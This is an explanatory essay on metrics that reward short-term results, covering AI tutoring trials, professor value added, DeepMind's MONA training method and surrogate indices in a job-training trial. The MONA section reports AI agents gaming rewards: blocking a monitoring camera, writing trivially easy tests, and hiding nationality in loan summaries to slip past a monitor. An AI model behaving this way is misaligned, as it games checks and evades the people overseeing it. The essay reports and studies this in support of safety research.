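| Average score out of 100 | Practice, with any help | Rank | Exam, without help | Rank |
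|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 1 | 31.7 | Tied for 1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 2 | 26.7 | 3 |
| No AI | 28.4 | 3 | 32.1 | Tied for 1 |

Each AI group's score is the no-AI average plus the difference the researchers estimated after adjusting for earlier grades and other factors. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. A school choosing between GPT Base and textbooks alone would pick GPT Base if it went by the practice scores, but textbooks if it went by the exam scores.

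The size of the exam loss is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 30%, and a simpler, preregistered comparison gives a loss of 3.5 points instead of 5.4.

GPT Base users did not notice the harm. In a survey after each exam, they did not think they had learned less or performed worse than the group without AI. GPT Tutor users thought they had done better on the exam than that group, although their scores were practically the same. Unlike the shoppers who rated a chatbot before their purchase arrived, these students had already taken the exam without AI. But a student who gets stuck on an exam problem cannot tell whether a different kind of practice would have helped.

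### Copying the answer

GPT Base could have harmed learning by making mistakes or by letting students copy its answers. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that when the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right 51% of the time and used a wrong method 42% of the time.

If students had learned those wrong methods, they should have lost the most marks on exam problems that matched the practice problems GPT-4 got wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign of this. During practice, GPT-4's arithmetic slips hurt students' scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although high school students should find slips easier to catch. This suggests many students were copying without checking. Requests like "what is the answer?" made up 31% of the first messages students sent to GPT Base.

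GPT Tutor's instructions included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. The model was instructed to ask for the student's work first, to start with as little help as possible and never to give the full solution. By the fourth session, its users most often opened by proposing their own answer. Because GPT Tutor had both the correct solutions and a ban on revealing them, the trial cannot separate their effects, but the evidence of copying suggests that the ban mattered more for the exam.

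A more accurate model could make practice scores even more misleading. A student who copied every answer from GPT Base would have got about half right. Copying from a model that never made mistakes would produce a nearly perfect practice score, far above GPT Tutor's 64.5. A school that ranked tutors by practice scores would then choose the one that gives the answers away.

### Calculus professors at the US Air Force Academy

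Human teachers can also look better or worse depending on when their students are tested. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. Professors are normally hard to compare because strong students may choose the best ones, some professors grade generously, and students with a bad professor may drop the subject.

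The academy's rules remove most of these problems. It assigns students to classes at random, and every introductory calculus class has the same syllabus and takes the same exams at the same time. Professors grade the exams together, with one grading question 1 for all students and another grading question 2, so a lenient professor cannot raise only their own students' scores. Professors also don't set their own quizzes in this course. Every student must then take courses that build on calculus, such as Calculus II, physics and aeronautics, again with randomly assigned professors.

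Carrell and West estimated each calculus professor's *value added*, meaning how much better or worse their students did than comparable students of other professors. They estimated it separately for the calculus course and the follow-on courses. In both, a professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' scores by about 5% of a standard deviation, which is a small effect.

But the professors who raised calculus scores were not the ones who raised later scores. An estimated −14% of a professor's effect on calculus scores lasted into the follow-on courses, meaning that a positive effect in calculus predicted a small negative one later. Studies of schoolteachers that Carrell and West cite found that 20% to 50% of a teacher's effect lasted for a year.

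| Two rankings of the calculus professors | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Value added in calculus and in follow-on courses | −0.68 |
| Student evaluations and value added in calculus | 0.36 |
| Student evaluations and value added in follow-on courses | −0.31 |

The professor who ranked last by students' results in follow-on courses ranked seventh by their calculus results and sixth in student evaluations. Students of less experienced instructors without doctorates tended to do better in calculus and worse in later courses. Promoting professors on either calculus exam results or student evaluations would therefore have tended to favour those whose students later struggled.

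The evidence that professors who excel in their own course harm their students' later results is weaker than the −0.68 suggests. Carrell and West conclude that such professors do harm on average, but their main model implies a correlation of only about −0.15 between the two kinds of value added, and they report that the underlying estimate is not statistically significant. The estimate's 95% interval allows a strong correlation in either direction.

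The method probably exaggerates the contrast. Some classes do well in both calculus and later courses, and the model attributes most of that shared success to the class instead of the professor. The estimates for professors therefore mainly reflect differences between the two sets of results, which pushes the rankings apart. A rough calculation from the published variances suggests that a true correlation of −0.15 would appear as about −0.5 or −0.6 in these estimates. The results for evaluations and experience use the same estimates, so they may be exaggerated too. The safer conclusion is that a professor's success in calculus was a poor guide to how their students would do in later courses.

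Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Professors received the exam in advance, so some may have taught closely to it while more experienced colleagues taught the subject more broadly. Those who taught to the exam would be front-loading, whether or not they meant to. *StudentBench* (2026), which compares AI and human tutors on preparation for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, guards against this by never showing its AI tutors the final test and forbidding them to speculate about its contents.

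### Tests after a week, 45 days and two years

The Turkish students took their exam minutes after practising, so the exam was also an early measurement. It could have missed gains that take time to show or losses that build up over months.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a gain that seems to have lasted at least a week. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. On an unannounced second test about a week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead.

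The second lead is only borderline evidence (p = 0.068), but the first is probably inflated because students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test. Nobody broke them on the second. The students who had been allowed AI also judged its effect on their scores well. After the second test, they estimated on average that access had raised their scores by 3.0 points, while students who had not had access thought it would have raised theirs by 25.5.

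In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui randomly assigned 120 business undergraduates to study topics in AI with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the other group 68.5%. The reported statistics imply that only about 85 students took the test, so the result could be misleading if different kinds of students dropped out of each group.

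The longest record comes from China, where *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 secondary school students for 30 months and compared those who had started using AI with those who had not yet started.

| After students began using AI | Change |
|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% |
| Time spent on homework | −30% |
| Monthly closed-book exams, within six months | −20% |
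| Entrance exams for high school and university, after about two years | −18% and −24% |

A teacher who saw only homework would have thought these students were improving. But the students chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were already losing interest in school, which would lower their exam scores anyway. Harm from AI is more plausible because, according to Strömberg and colleagues, the losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of users who finished their homework very quickly and scored high on it. Users who spent about as long on homework as everyone else lost little.

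### Newer models and different habits

The Turkish trial used a 2023 model that was wrong about half the time on the practice problems, and current models are far more accurate. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether accuracy solves the problem. They gave participants a series of fraction problems and let some participants use GPT-5, which had the correct solutions. They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems.

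In their better-controlled experiment, which had a final sample of 585 people, those who had used the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. The difference came mainly from people who said they had used the AI to get answers. They solved 65%, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%. Even an accurate model can therefore reduce how many problems people solve on their own, at least a few minutes later and when nothing depends on their score.

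Contractor and Reyes found a similar split. Students who had AI do the work for them handed in essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later were slightly below average. Probably fewer than ten students used AI this way, and people who choose to copy may differ from those who ask for explanations.

Experiments that steer students towards one habit or the other avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, in which researchers used instructions, hints or required notes to make students do more of the thinking. Later test scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

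Trials of purpose-built tutors are also mostly encouraging. In *StudentBench*, students learned about as much from AI tutors as from human ones. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the learning platform Eedi, 165 British pupils worked with either human tutors or an AI whose messages were checked by human tutors before being sent. The AI group did at least as well on every measure. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found that pupils revising for British science exams scored 0.33 standard deviations higher with an AI tutor than with their usual revision. However, 31% of pupils missed the final test, and more of them were in the control group.

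Across 14 other experiments that Contractor and Reyes combined, AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. On balance, the evidence now favours AI tutors that make students do the work, at least over days or weeks. The longer studies of unrestricted chatbots are more worrying than the short ones. But the longest delay in these randomised trials was 45 days, and the two-year losses come from students who chose to use AI rather than being assigned to it.

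### If the tool is always there

Some people would object that students will always have AI, so a test without it measures the wrong thing. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that calculators reduced the need for arithmetic, but they reply that AI is unreliable and people need skill to catch its mistakes. That reply was strong when the tool was right 51% of the time, but it is much weaker for school mathematics today.

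Unaided skill still matters where the rules require it, as in the Chinese entrance exams. It may also matter for later learning. A student who never understood calculus could have trouble following an aeronautics course, even with an AI system that can do every calculation.

Bastani and colleagues, Contractor and Reyes, and Liu and colleagues all took the AI away for the final test, so their results cannot settle this objection. A trial could settle it by letting everyone use AI on a later, harder task and comparing people who had practised with AI to people who had practised without it. If both groups did equally well, losing unaided skill would matter little for that kind of work. If those who had practised without AI did better, students would have a reason to learn the skill even if they expected always to have AI.

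## Training an agent to look only one step ahead

Chatbots that pleased customers and tutors that gave students the answers looked good until later results came in. Developers could train AI systems on those later results, but then an agent can get more reward by interfering with the results or with how people measure them. To prevent this, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind deliberately shorten the optimisation horizon. Their method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), credits each action only with its own immediate reward. An overseer, who can be a person or another AI model, adds a judgement of how useful the action will be later.

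### Moves that pay off only later

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. A single action can be enough, as when a chatbot flatters a user who is about to rate its reply. *Multi-step reward hacking* requires at least two actions. Often an early action earns no reward itself but makes undeserved reward available later.

One of the team's test environments, Camera Dropbox, is a puzzle on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push only one box into the hole. It gets 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box falling in. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in both boxes and collect both points, but blocking the camera earns nothing by itself.

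Let rₜ be the reward for the current action, γ the discount factor and Aₜ the overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA sets γ to 0, which removes every term after the first, and favours the action with the highest value of

rₜ + Aₜ

Suppose the intended route takes six moves and the route that blocks the camera takes 15. With γ at 1, the intended route earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the other earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85. Ordinary training therefore reinforces every move towards the camera.

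In this experiment, MONA's approval was the number of points a well-behaved agent could still expect from the new position. A move in the right direction leaves five more moves, so it is worth −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. A move towards the camera might leave seven, so it is worth −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. The detour therefore scores 0.02 lower, even though nobody told the overseer to watch for blocked cameras.

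Approval is in effect a closing value that the overseer adds after every action. The overseer can take a long time to decide on this value, and even commission research, but must not look at what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simplified causal model, that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is.

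### Three experiments

In the two experiments with language models, both training methods used the same rewards for each step. They differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but it was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. This imitates work in which an overseer relies on the agent for part of the evaluation. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so easy that useless code could pass them, so it scored well on its own tests and badly on hidden ones. The MONA-trained model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise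 too good at these problems to learn much.

In the second task, the model summarised an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The correct answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality every time, but the designers wanted the model to ignore nationality. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary.

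Ordinary training produced a near-perfect score with almost no penalties. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the score fell sharply, so the summaries must have encoded nationality indirectly. Early in training, a frozen copy of the original model could use these hints about as well as the agent. Later the agent did much better than the copy, which suggests it had learned to read its own hints. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

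The Camera Dropbox figures come from *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent researcher's analysis of data the team had released. With ordinary training, agents hacked the reward in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, they never hacked it and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

The drop in measured performance is clearest in the loan task, where MONA lowered the score by nearly 0.6 points. The designers did not want those points, so the lower score was not a real loss. But the researchers built all three environments so that hacking earned the highest score. The experiments therefore cannot show how much performance MONA would lose on tasks where a long, surprising plan is a good one.

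### How much of the work approval did

Some of the good behaviour may have come from the models' starting habits. In *43 - David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, a co-author of MONA, why the agent wrote thorough tests at all. An easy test can be just as correct as a thorough one, so an overseer scoring only correctness would approve of both equally. Lindner replied that the rating model probably slightly preferred thorough tests, even though its instructions didn't tell it to. His team had not tried scoring correctness alone. He considers the setup realistic because a human reviewer would also find ten copies of the same test odd.

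The loan task is also weak evidence that approval can teach an agent to plan. The monitor's penalties averaged less than 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1 under both methods, so the models learned very little from them. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and ordinary training still produced disguised hints. The MONA agent probably wrote neutral summaries because the original model already did so and no later reward trained it to do otherwise. That supports cutting off later rewards.

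Camera Dropbox is a better test of the incentive. The researchers started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera. It unlearned the habit and learned the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as a new agent needed. So the agent didn't need good starting habits in this test, at least when approval was perfect.

Perfect approval is hard to get. In the worked example, the right move beats the detour by only 0.02, so a small error in the overseer's estimate can reverse their order. When random errors were added, agents that looked one step ahead did the task less reliably. Counting several steps of real reward before adding the approval made them more capable, but hacking returned when the horizon was long enough. Even with large errors, some horizon in between gave good results without hacking, and it could be longer when blocking the camera took more boxes. A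 designer who doesn't know what the hack is can't know how many steps it takes, and so has to err toward a short horizon.

A longer horizon does not always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem where an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The longer-sighted agent takes a bigger early reward because it doesn't see the loss that follows.

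Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that learned from examples. It estimated how likely each action was to be part of intended behaviour and how likely to be part of a hack, and the reward was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most results come from a single run. This overseer had also learned what hacking looks like, whereas MONA is meant for overseers who would not recognise it.

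### Approval that lets outcomes back in

Approval that depends on outcomes can fail to prevent hacking, as Farquhar and colleagues showed with a variant of the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the resulting score as the approval in place of the monitor's rating. The agent again made hidden use of nationality, even though it was still looking only one step ahead. It had learned to vary the tone of its summaries in ways that swayed the frozen copy.

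The researchers rank six ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the job themselves. In a less restrictive version, the overseer asks whether the action looks useful, assuming the agent will carry on. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the whole plan play out in the real world and approves according to the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

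Between these extremes, an overseer could consult a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Traders in the loan task might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The price would rise, and the overseer would approve the summary without learning why it had risen.

Filan argues that approval fails when the overseer can foresee a plan's good result but not the bad means of achieving it. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to reward the plan, and one who foresees both will reject it. Filan uses AI researcher Richard Ngo's example of an AI system that writes a book. The reader approves the first paragraph because they imagine a book that sells well, without realising that it will sell as propaganda. Lindner thinks a person is unlikely to foresee the sales but miss the propaganda, but agrees that a prediction market could.

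In Filan's other example, which is closer to what advisers do, an AI system proposes setting up a company with instructions to maximise profit. The overseer can be fairly sure the company will make money without having any idea how.

### Supervising the process

The idea of judging steps instead of results is older than MONA. Stuhlmüller and Byun made a detailed case for it in *The spectrum* (2022), written for Ought, a non-profit that built AI tools for research. They contrast systems that developers train end to end on final results with systems that people supervise one understandable reasoning step at a time. Engineers similarly relied on understanding the plan and the parts when they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space, which nobody had seen it do before.

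They give two reasons to supervise the process. It works for tasks whose outcomes arrive too late to learn from, such as forecasting a vaccine's effects over decades, and it leaves no outcome measure for the system to game. But they concede that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single measure, and that it had already displaced more structured systems in vision and language. They expect strong pressure to optimise even well-understood components for an overall result.

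That pressure also changed the meaning of "process supervision." Lindner says the term once described something like MONA, but people now use it for giving a reward at each step while still training on the sum of those rewards. Ordinary training in the MONA experiments worked this way, and it produced hacking in both language-model tasks.

A model can game step scores without any tampering. *VeriGate* (2026) describes training a model only on another model's scores for its reasoning steps. Those scores rose quickly, but the share of correct final answers barely changed. In one example, a neatly laid-out solution scored high despite a basic error. The paper's method still checks the final answer and uses step scores only when that check gives the model nothing to learn from.

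Lengthening the horizon doesn't fix a flawed score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a model trained over whole conversations with simulated users. Its training score kept rising, while its results on a separate evaluation improved at first and then declined. It also picked up some of the same habits as a model trained one reply at a time, such as asking several questions at once.

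### Good advice that the overseer does not understand

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA will not teach an agent a brilliant plan if the overseer can't see why it is good. Their example is move 37 in the second game between Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move turned out to be excellent, but it looked like a mistake to top players, so a human overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Giving up such moves in Go would have no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly and no hack is possible.

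Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example exaggerates the problem. Lee Sedol did not dismiss the move, and commentators found it unusual but could start to make sense of it. Other AI moves, especially in openings, look bad until someone plays out about ten more moves. A typical game lasts around 200 moves, so an overseer with modest lookahead could learn to approve many of these moves.

Lindner's broader reply is that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. He often recognises that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he would never have thought of it. There is also a mathematical reason to expect some improvement over the overseer. Suppose each action's approval rating equals the result an expert would get by taking over after it. The expert's own choice is always among the options, so an agent that picks the highest-rated option at every step does at least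 as well as the expert. This assumes the ratings are accurate, which is least likely for the unfamiliar plans in dispute.

Filan proposes measuring the loss by training a Go program to win approval from an overseer program that plays like a strong amateur. The gap between the trained program and the best Go programs would show how much good play the overseer had failed to recognise. Go has no hidden hacks, so the test would isolate this loss.

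In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought people could still detect and fix most reward hacking. Lindner said the team had wanted more realistic demonstrations, but that language-model agents were too weak for them when the work began.

### Foresight or hindsight

Liang and colleagues, who trained the shopping chatbots, want evaluators to see an outcome before they judge, because an adviser can manipulate their predictions. Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight feedback encourages multi-step hacking, and they cite their loan experiment with the frozen copy. They would keep judging by foresight and deal with flattery and false claims by other means, such as giving overseers better tools.

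Each side tested its method under conditions that suited it. The shopping chatbot could mislead customers about a product's features but could not change those features. In the loan task, the outcome score rewarded something the designers did not want. MONA would not have helped the shoppers if they had been the overseers. The misleading chatbot learned roughly through ordinary training on ratings of single replies, which Lindner describes as already close to MONA.

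Ought illustrates the choice with a business adviser, and an example with made-up numbers can show what the choice depends on. Suppose an AI system advises a chain of gyms. In January it can recommend any of four plans. After hearing the adviser's case, the manager forecasts the year's profit from each plan.

| Plan (profit in $ thousands) | Manager's forecast | Reported profit in December | True profit |
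|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Delay writing off unpaid fees | 97 | 120 | 97 |
| Unfamiliar pricing scheme | 95 | 115 | 115 |
| Oversold expansion | 125 | 80 | 80 |

Training on the manager's approval favours the expansion, which actually earns 80, while training on reported profit favours delaying the write-offs, which actually earns 97. Delaying the write-offs is the multi-step hack, because it gains nothing in January and makes December's accounts look better than they should.

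The owner could protect the forecast by having an analyst check the adviser's claims against independent data. If the forecast for the expansion then fell to 85, the current plan, which has a true profit of 100, would get the most approval. The owner could instead protect the outcome by having an outside auditor decide when to write off fees. Reported profit would then match true profit for all four plans, and training on it would favour the pricing scheme, which has a true profit of 115.

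If the outcome is secure, hindsight is better here because it can reward a plan the manager underrates. If the manager could foresee that the pricing scheme would earn 115, approval would reward it too, without the wait until December. If the owner can secure only the forecast, approval is better. If neither is secure, the choice depends on which failure costs more. The write-off plan loses only 3 in this example, but it could have lost 80 and still looked excellent in the accounts.

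Simulating December instead of waiting for it would protect against the expansion if the simulator had no access to the adviser's pitch. It would protect against the write-offs only if the simulator calculated what members actually paid. A simulator that reproduced the chain's own accounts would favor delaying the write-offs.

Ought also describes a compromise in which a predictor of long-term results chooses among plans that people judge about equally good. After the analyst's check, the manager rates three of the gym plans between 95 and 100. A predictor of reported profit would choose the one that delays write-offs, so the compromise still needs the auditor.

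The gym's owner can wait a year and check the results. For advice about a pension or a power station, training on real outcomes could take 30 years, so the developer has to rely on someone's forecast. Hindsight simulation moves the forecasting from the overseer to the simulator, which is an improvement only if the simulator predicts better or is harder for the adviser to influence.

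## A job-training trial scored after three years and after nine

A government choosing between training programmes may have to wait a decade to learn which one keeps more people in work. Researchers followed one trial in California long enough to compare its results after three years with those after nine.

### Jobs first or education first

In the 1980s California set up Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a programme to help people on welfare find work. MDRC, a non-profit research organisation, ran a randomised trial of it in six counties. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four of them: Riverside, Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. In Riverside, 4,405 welfare recipients were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group that could not use its extra services. Researchers followed both groups' jobs and earnings for nine years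 through unemployment-insurance records.

Riverside County's GAIN staff urged people to take any job they could find, an approach known as "work first". The other three counties put more weight on education and training, which keep people out of work for a while but may lead to better jobs.

Over the first three years, Riverside's programme group had an employment rate 10.8 percentage points above the control group's and earned $354 more per quarter (in 1999 dollars). Riverside became famous for having the largest effect on earnings of any county in the trial. Other states copied it, and Los Angeles rebuilt its own programme around quick job placement in the mid-1990s. The federal welfare law of 1996 pushed states the same way, though Riverside's results were only one reason for the law.

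### Six more years of records

Athey and colleagues report Riverside's average effects from the start of the trial to various dates, and subtraction gives the effect in each three-year period.

| Programme group minus control group, Riverside | Employment rate | Earnings per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | +10.8 points | +$354 |
| Years 4–6 | +6.2 points | +$290 |
| Years 7–9 | +2.2 points | +$103 |
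| All nine years | +6.4 points | +$249 |

The programme still helped on average, but anyone who expected the three-year employment effect to last would have overestimated the nine-year average by about 70%.

A fading effect in Riverside doesn't show that education works better, because the other counties' effects could have faded too. In *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN*, Hotz, Imbens and Klerman compared the two approaches directly and found that the work-first programmes did better in the early years but lost this advantage later. Their published 2006 version goes further and finds education and training more effective in the longer term. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the work-first programmes lost their lead, but less certain that education overtook them.

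This comparison rests on weaker evidence than the trial itself. The trial randomly assigned people to the programme within each county, but it did not randomly assign them to counties. Riverside's participants differed markedly from those in the other counties in ethnicity and in their earlier work and earnings, so Hotz and colleagues had to adjust for such differences statistically. The adjustment can fail if the records leave out something important, such as how easy it was to find work locally. The control groups offer a partial check because none of them received the programme, so their results should look alike in every county if the adjustment worked.

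The ranking also depends on whether the scorer averages all nine years or looks only at the last few. Before any adjustment for population, Riverside still had the largest effect of the four counties on employment averaged over the nine years, because its early lead counts towards that average. A government that wants people off welfare quickly could still reasonably choose Riverside's approach, but one that cares mainly about long-term outcomes has much less reason to.

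### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

Athey and colleagues propose a *surrogate index*, which combines several early outcomes into a prediction of the late one, so that choosing a programme doesn't require waiting nine years. Building the index takes three steps.

First, the scorer finds people whose early and late outcomes are both known. They need not have taken part in the new trial. A regression on their records estimates how the early outcomes together predict the late one. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog writes out a simple version, in which each quarter's employment has its own weight:

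employment after 9 years = a + b₁ × (employment in quarter 1) + … + b₆ × (employment in quarter 6) + error

Second, the scorer puts each participant's early outcomes from the new trial into this formula to predict their late outcome. Third, the scorer subtracts the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's to get the estimated long-term effect.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Riverside's trial as if they didn't know its later results. They fitted the formula to 13,725 people in the other three counties, ignoring who had been in the programme there, and applied it to the first few quarters in Riverside. The formula used early employment, earnings and welfare receipt, along with people's characteristics and work history from before the trial, to predict the average employment rate over all 36 quarters. The programme's actual effect on that rate was 6.4 points,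 with a standard error of 1.2.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 (0.3) |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 (0.6) |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 (0.7) |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 (0.9) |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. Two other versions of the method gave 6.3 and 6.5 points. For earnings, the six-quarter index gave $239 a quarter, against a real effect of $249, while the average effect over those six quarters was $327. The index did better because it used data from the other counties to estimate how well early employment predicts later employment, whereas carrying the early effect forward assumes that it never fades.

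The agreement is impressive but slightly overstated, because the first six quarters are part of the nine-year average and contribute about 30% of the total effect. For the remaining quarters, which the index had to predict, it implies an effect of about 5.0 points, still close to the actual 5.3. But with all 36 quarters as inputs, the index should reproduce the trial's result exactly, and the published figure is 5.8 instead of 6.4, so gaps of half a point in the table mean little.

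A bigger problem is knowing how many quarters of data to use. After one quarter, the index predicted an effect of about 1 point, with a standard error of only 0.3. Six quarters look like the right number because we can compare the prediction with the nine-year result. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several past studies, which the next job-training trial could draw on.

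The test also compared Riverside's programme with no programme. A government choosing between work first and education needed to know whether an index could have predicted that work first would lose its lead, which the test did not examine. Even the crude early average correctly showed whether the programme was better or worse than no programme at every date in the table. Choosing between two programmes that both help is harder, because a modest error in either estimate can change which one ranks higher.

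### What has to stay the same

The index relies on random assignment, or a good substitute for it, and on two other assumptions. *Surrogacy*, which failed for advisers A and B, requires the treatment to affect the late outcome only through the measured early ones. *Comparability* requires the early outcomes to predict the late one the same way in the older data as in the new trial.

With one early outcome and straight-line relations, the effect of each assumption is easy to see. Let e be the treatment's effect on the early outcome, and let d be any effect on the late outcome that bypasses it. Let b be the amount by which the late outcome rises with each unit of the early one. Then

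predicted effect = b(old data) × e

true effect = b(new trial) × e + d

Surrogacy makes d zero, and comparability makes the two values of b equal. If both hold, the prediction is right on average.

Athey and colleagues had the nine-year records, so they could check both assumptions, which a scorer still waiting for late outcomes cannot do. Among people with the same background and the same record over the first three quarters, those in Riverside's programme still had an employment rate 2.4 percentage points higher over the nine years than those in the control group. Among people with the same record over the first six quarters, the gap was 0.4 points, well within chance. The first six quarters therefore seem to have captured most of the programme's effect on employment.

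The comparability assumption failed its test. Among people with the same background and first six quarters, those in Riverside worked 1.1 points less over the nine years than those in the other counties, a gap nearly three times its standard error. Weaker job markets in Riverside or late benefits from education in the other counties could explain this. The estimate still held up because a gap of the same size for everyone cancels out when the scorer subtracts the control group's prediction from the programme group's. The estimate would be biased if the gap were larger for people with good early outcomes than for people with poor ones, or the reverse.

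The estimate also depends heavily on the assumptions. If the scorer drops surrogacy and keeps comparability, six quarters of data are consistent with any nine-year effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. If the scorer drops comparability instead, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include zero, so the early records could not have shown that the programme helped unless the scorer made both assumptions. The small standard errors in the table don't include this uncertainty.

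### More jobs now and less work later

An invented example shows how a programme can raise the index and still do harm. Suppose older records show that people with a job at 18 months work 50% of the time in later years, while people without one work 20%. The index then gives each person 20%, plus 30 points if they have a job at 18 months.

With no programme, 40% of people have a job at 18 months. A work-first programme raises this to 60% by pushing people into insecure jobs, and those who take them go on to work only 30% of the time. An education programme lowers employment at 18 months to 30%, because some people are still in class. But its qualifications raise participants' later employment by 10 points, whether or not they had a job at 18 months.

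| | Job at 18 months | Predicted later employment | Actual later employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work first | 60% | 38% | 26% |
| No programme | 40% | 32% | 32% |
| Education | 30% | 29% | 39% |

The index reverses the true order. For work first, the actual figure is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% = 26%, which is worse than doing nothing. Riverside's real programme was not this bad, since its average effect stayed positive. In the example, surrogacy fails because having a job at 18 months doesn't show how secure the job is or what else a person has gained. A larger trial would only estimate the same wrong order more precisely.

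Extra early measurements might help. If the scorer also recorded the type of contract and any qualifications earned, the index could give an insecure job less weight and a certificate more. Athey and colleagues make the same point about online advertising. Clicks predict purchases when the adverts are informative, but clickbait earns clicks from people with no interest in the product. Clickbait distorts an index less if the index also includes time spent on the seller's website. They add that using several tests instead of one can reduce the damage from teaching to the test, which some of the calculus professors may have done.

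### Searching for whatever raises the index

An index is estimated from treatments that people chose for reasons other than raising it. Once a developer trains a system to raise the index, the system favors the treatments that raise it most, and the index is likely to be least reliable for those treatments.

Part of the problem is selection, which inflates the winning score even if the system doesn't exploit the index. Suppose a developer tries 100 changes to a product, and each change's index score is its true benefit plus an independent error of the same typical size. The winner's score will be about 3.5 times that size above average. The winner is probably still a good change, but about half of its lead will be error.

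Training can make the error larger because it can change the early outcome much more than past treatments did. In the straight-line formula, a mistake in b is multiplied by e. If b was 0.30 in the older data but is 0.20 for the new treatment, the prediction is 0.1 points too high when the treatment raises the early outcome by 1 point, and 4 points too high when the increase is 40 points. Athey and colleagues note that violations of comparability cause little bias when the treatment has little effect on the surrogates, but an optimiser is built to have a large effect on them.

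The index also gives no weight to d. If one change helps people and another harms them, both in ways the early measurements miss, training gives the system no reason to prefer the helpful one. If the harmful change raises the early outcome slightly more, training will favour it.

*Evaluating for the long term*, which came out of a workshop with 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, gives an example of this kind of gaming. A team finds that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends a notification every seven days to raise day-7 activity. To use invented numbers, suppose that before the notifications, 60% of users who came back on day 7 were active on day 60, compared with 20% of the rest. If the notifications bring back 1,000 extra people on day 7, the index predicts 400 extra users on day 60. But the earlier users came back because they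 liked the product, while the extra 1,000 came back because of a notification, which does nothing to make them like the product more.

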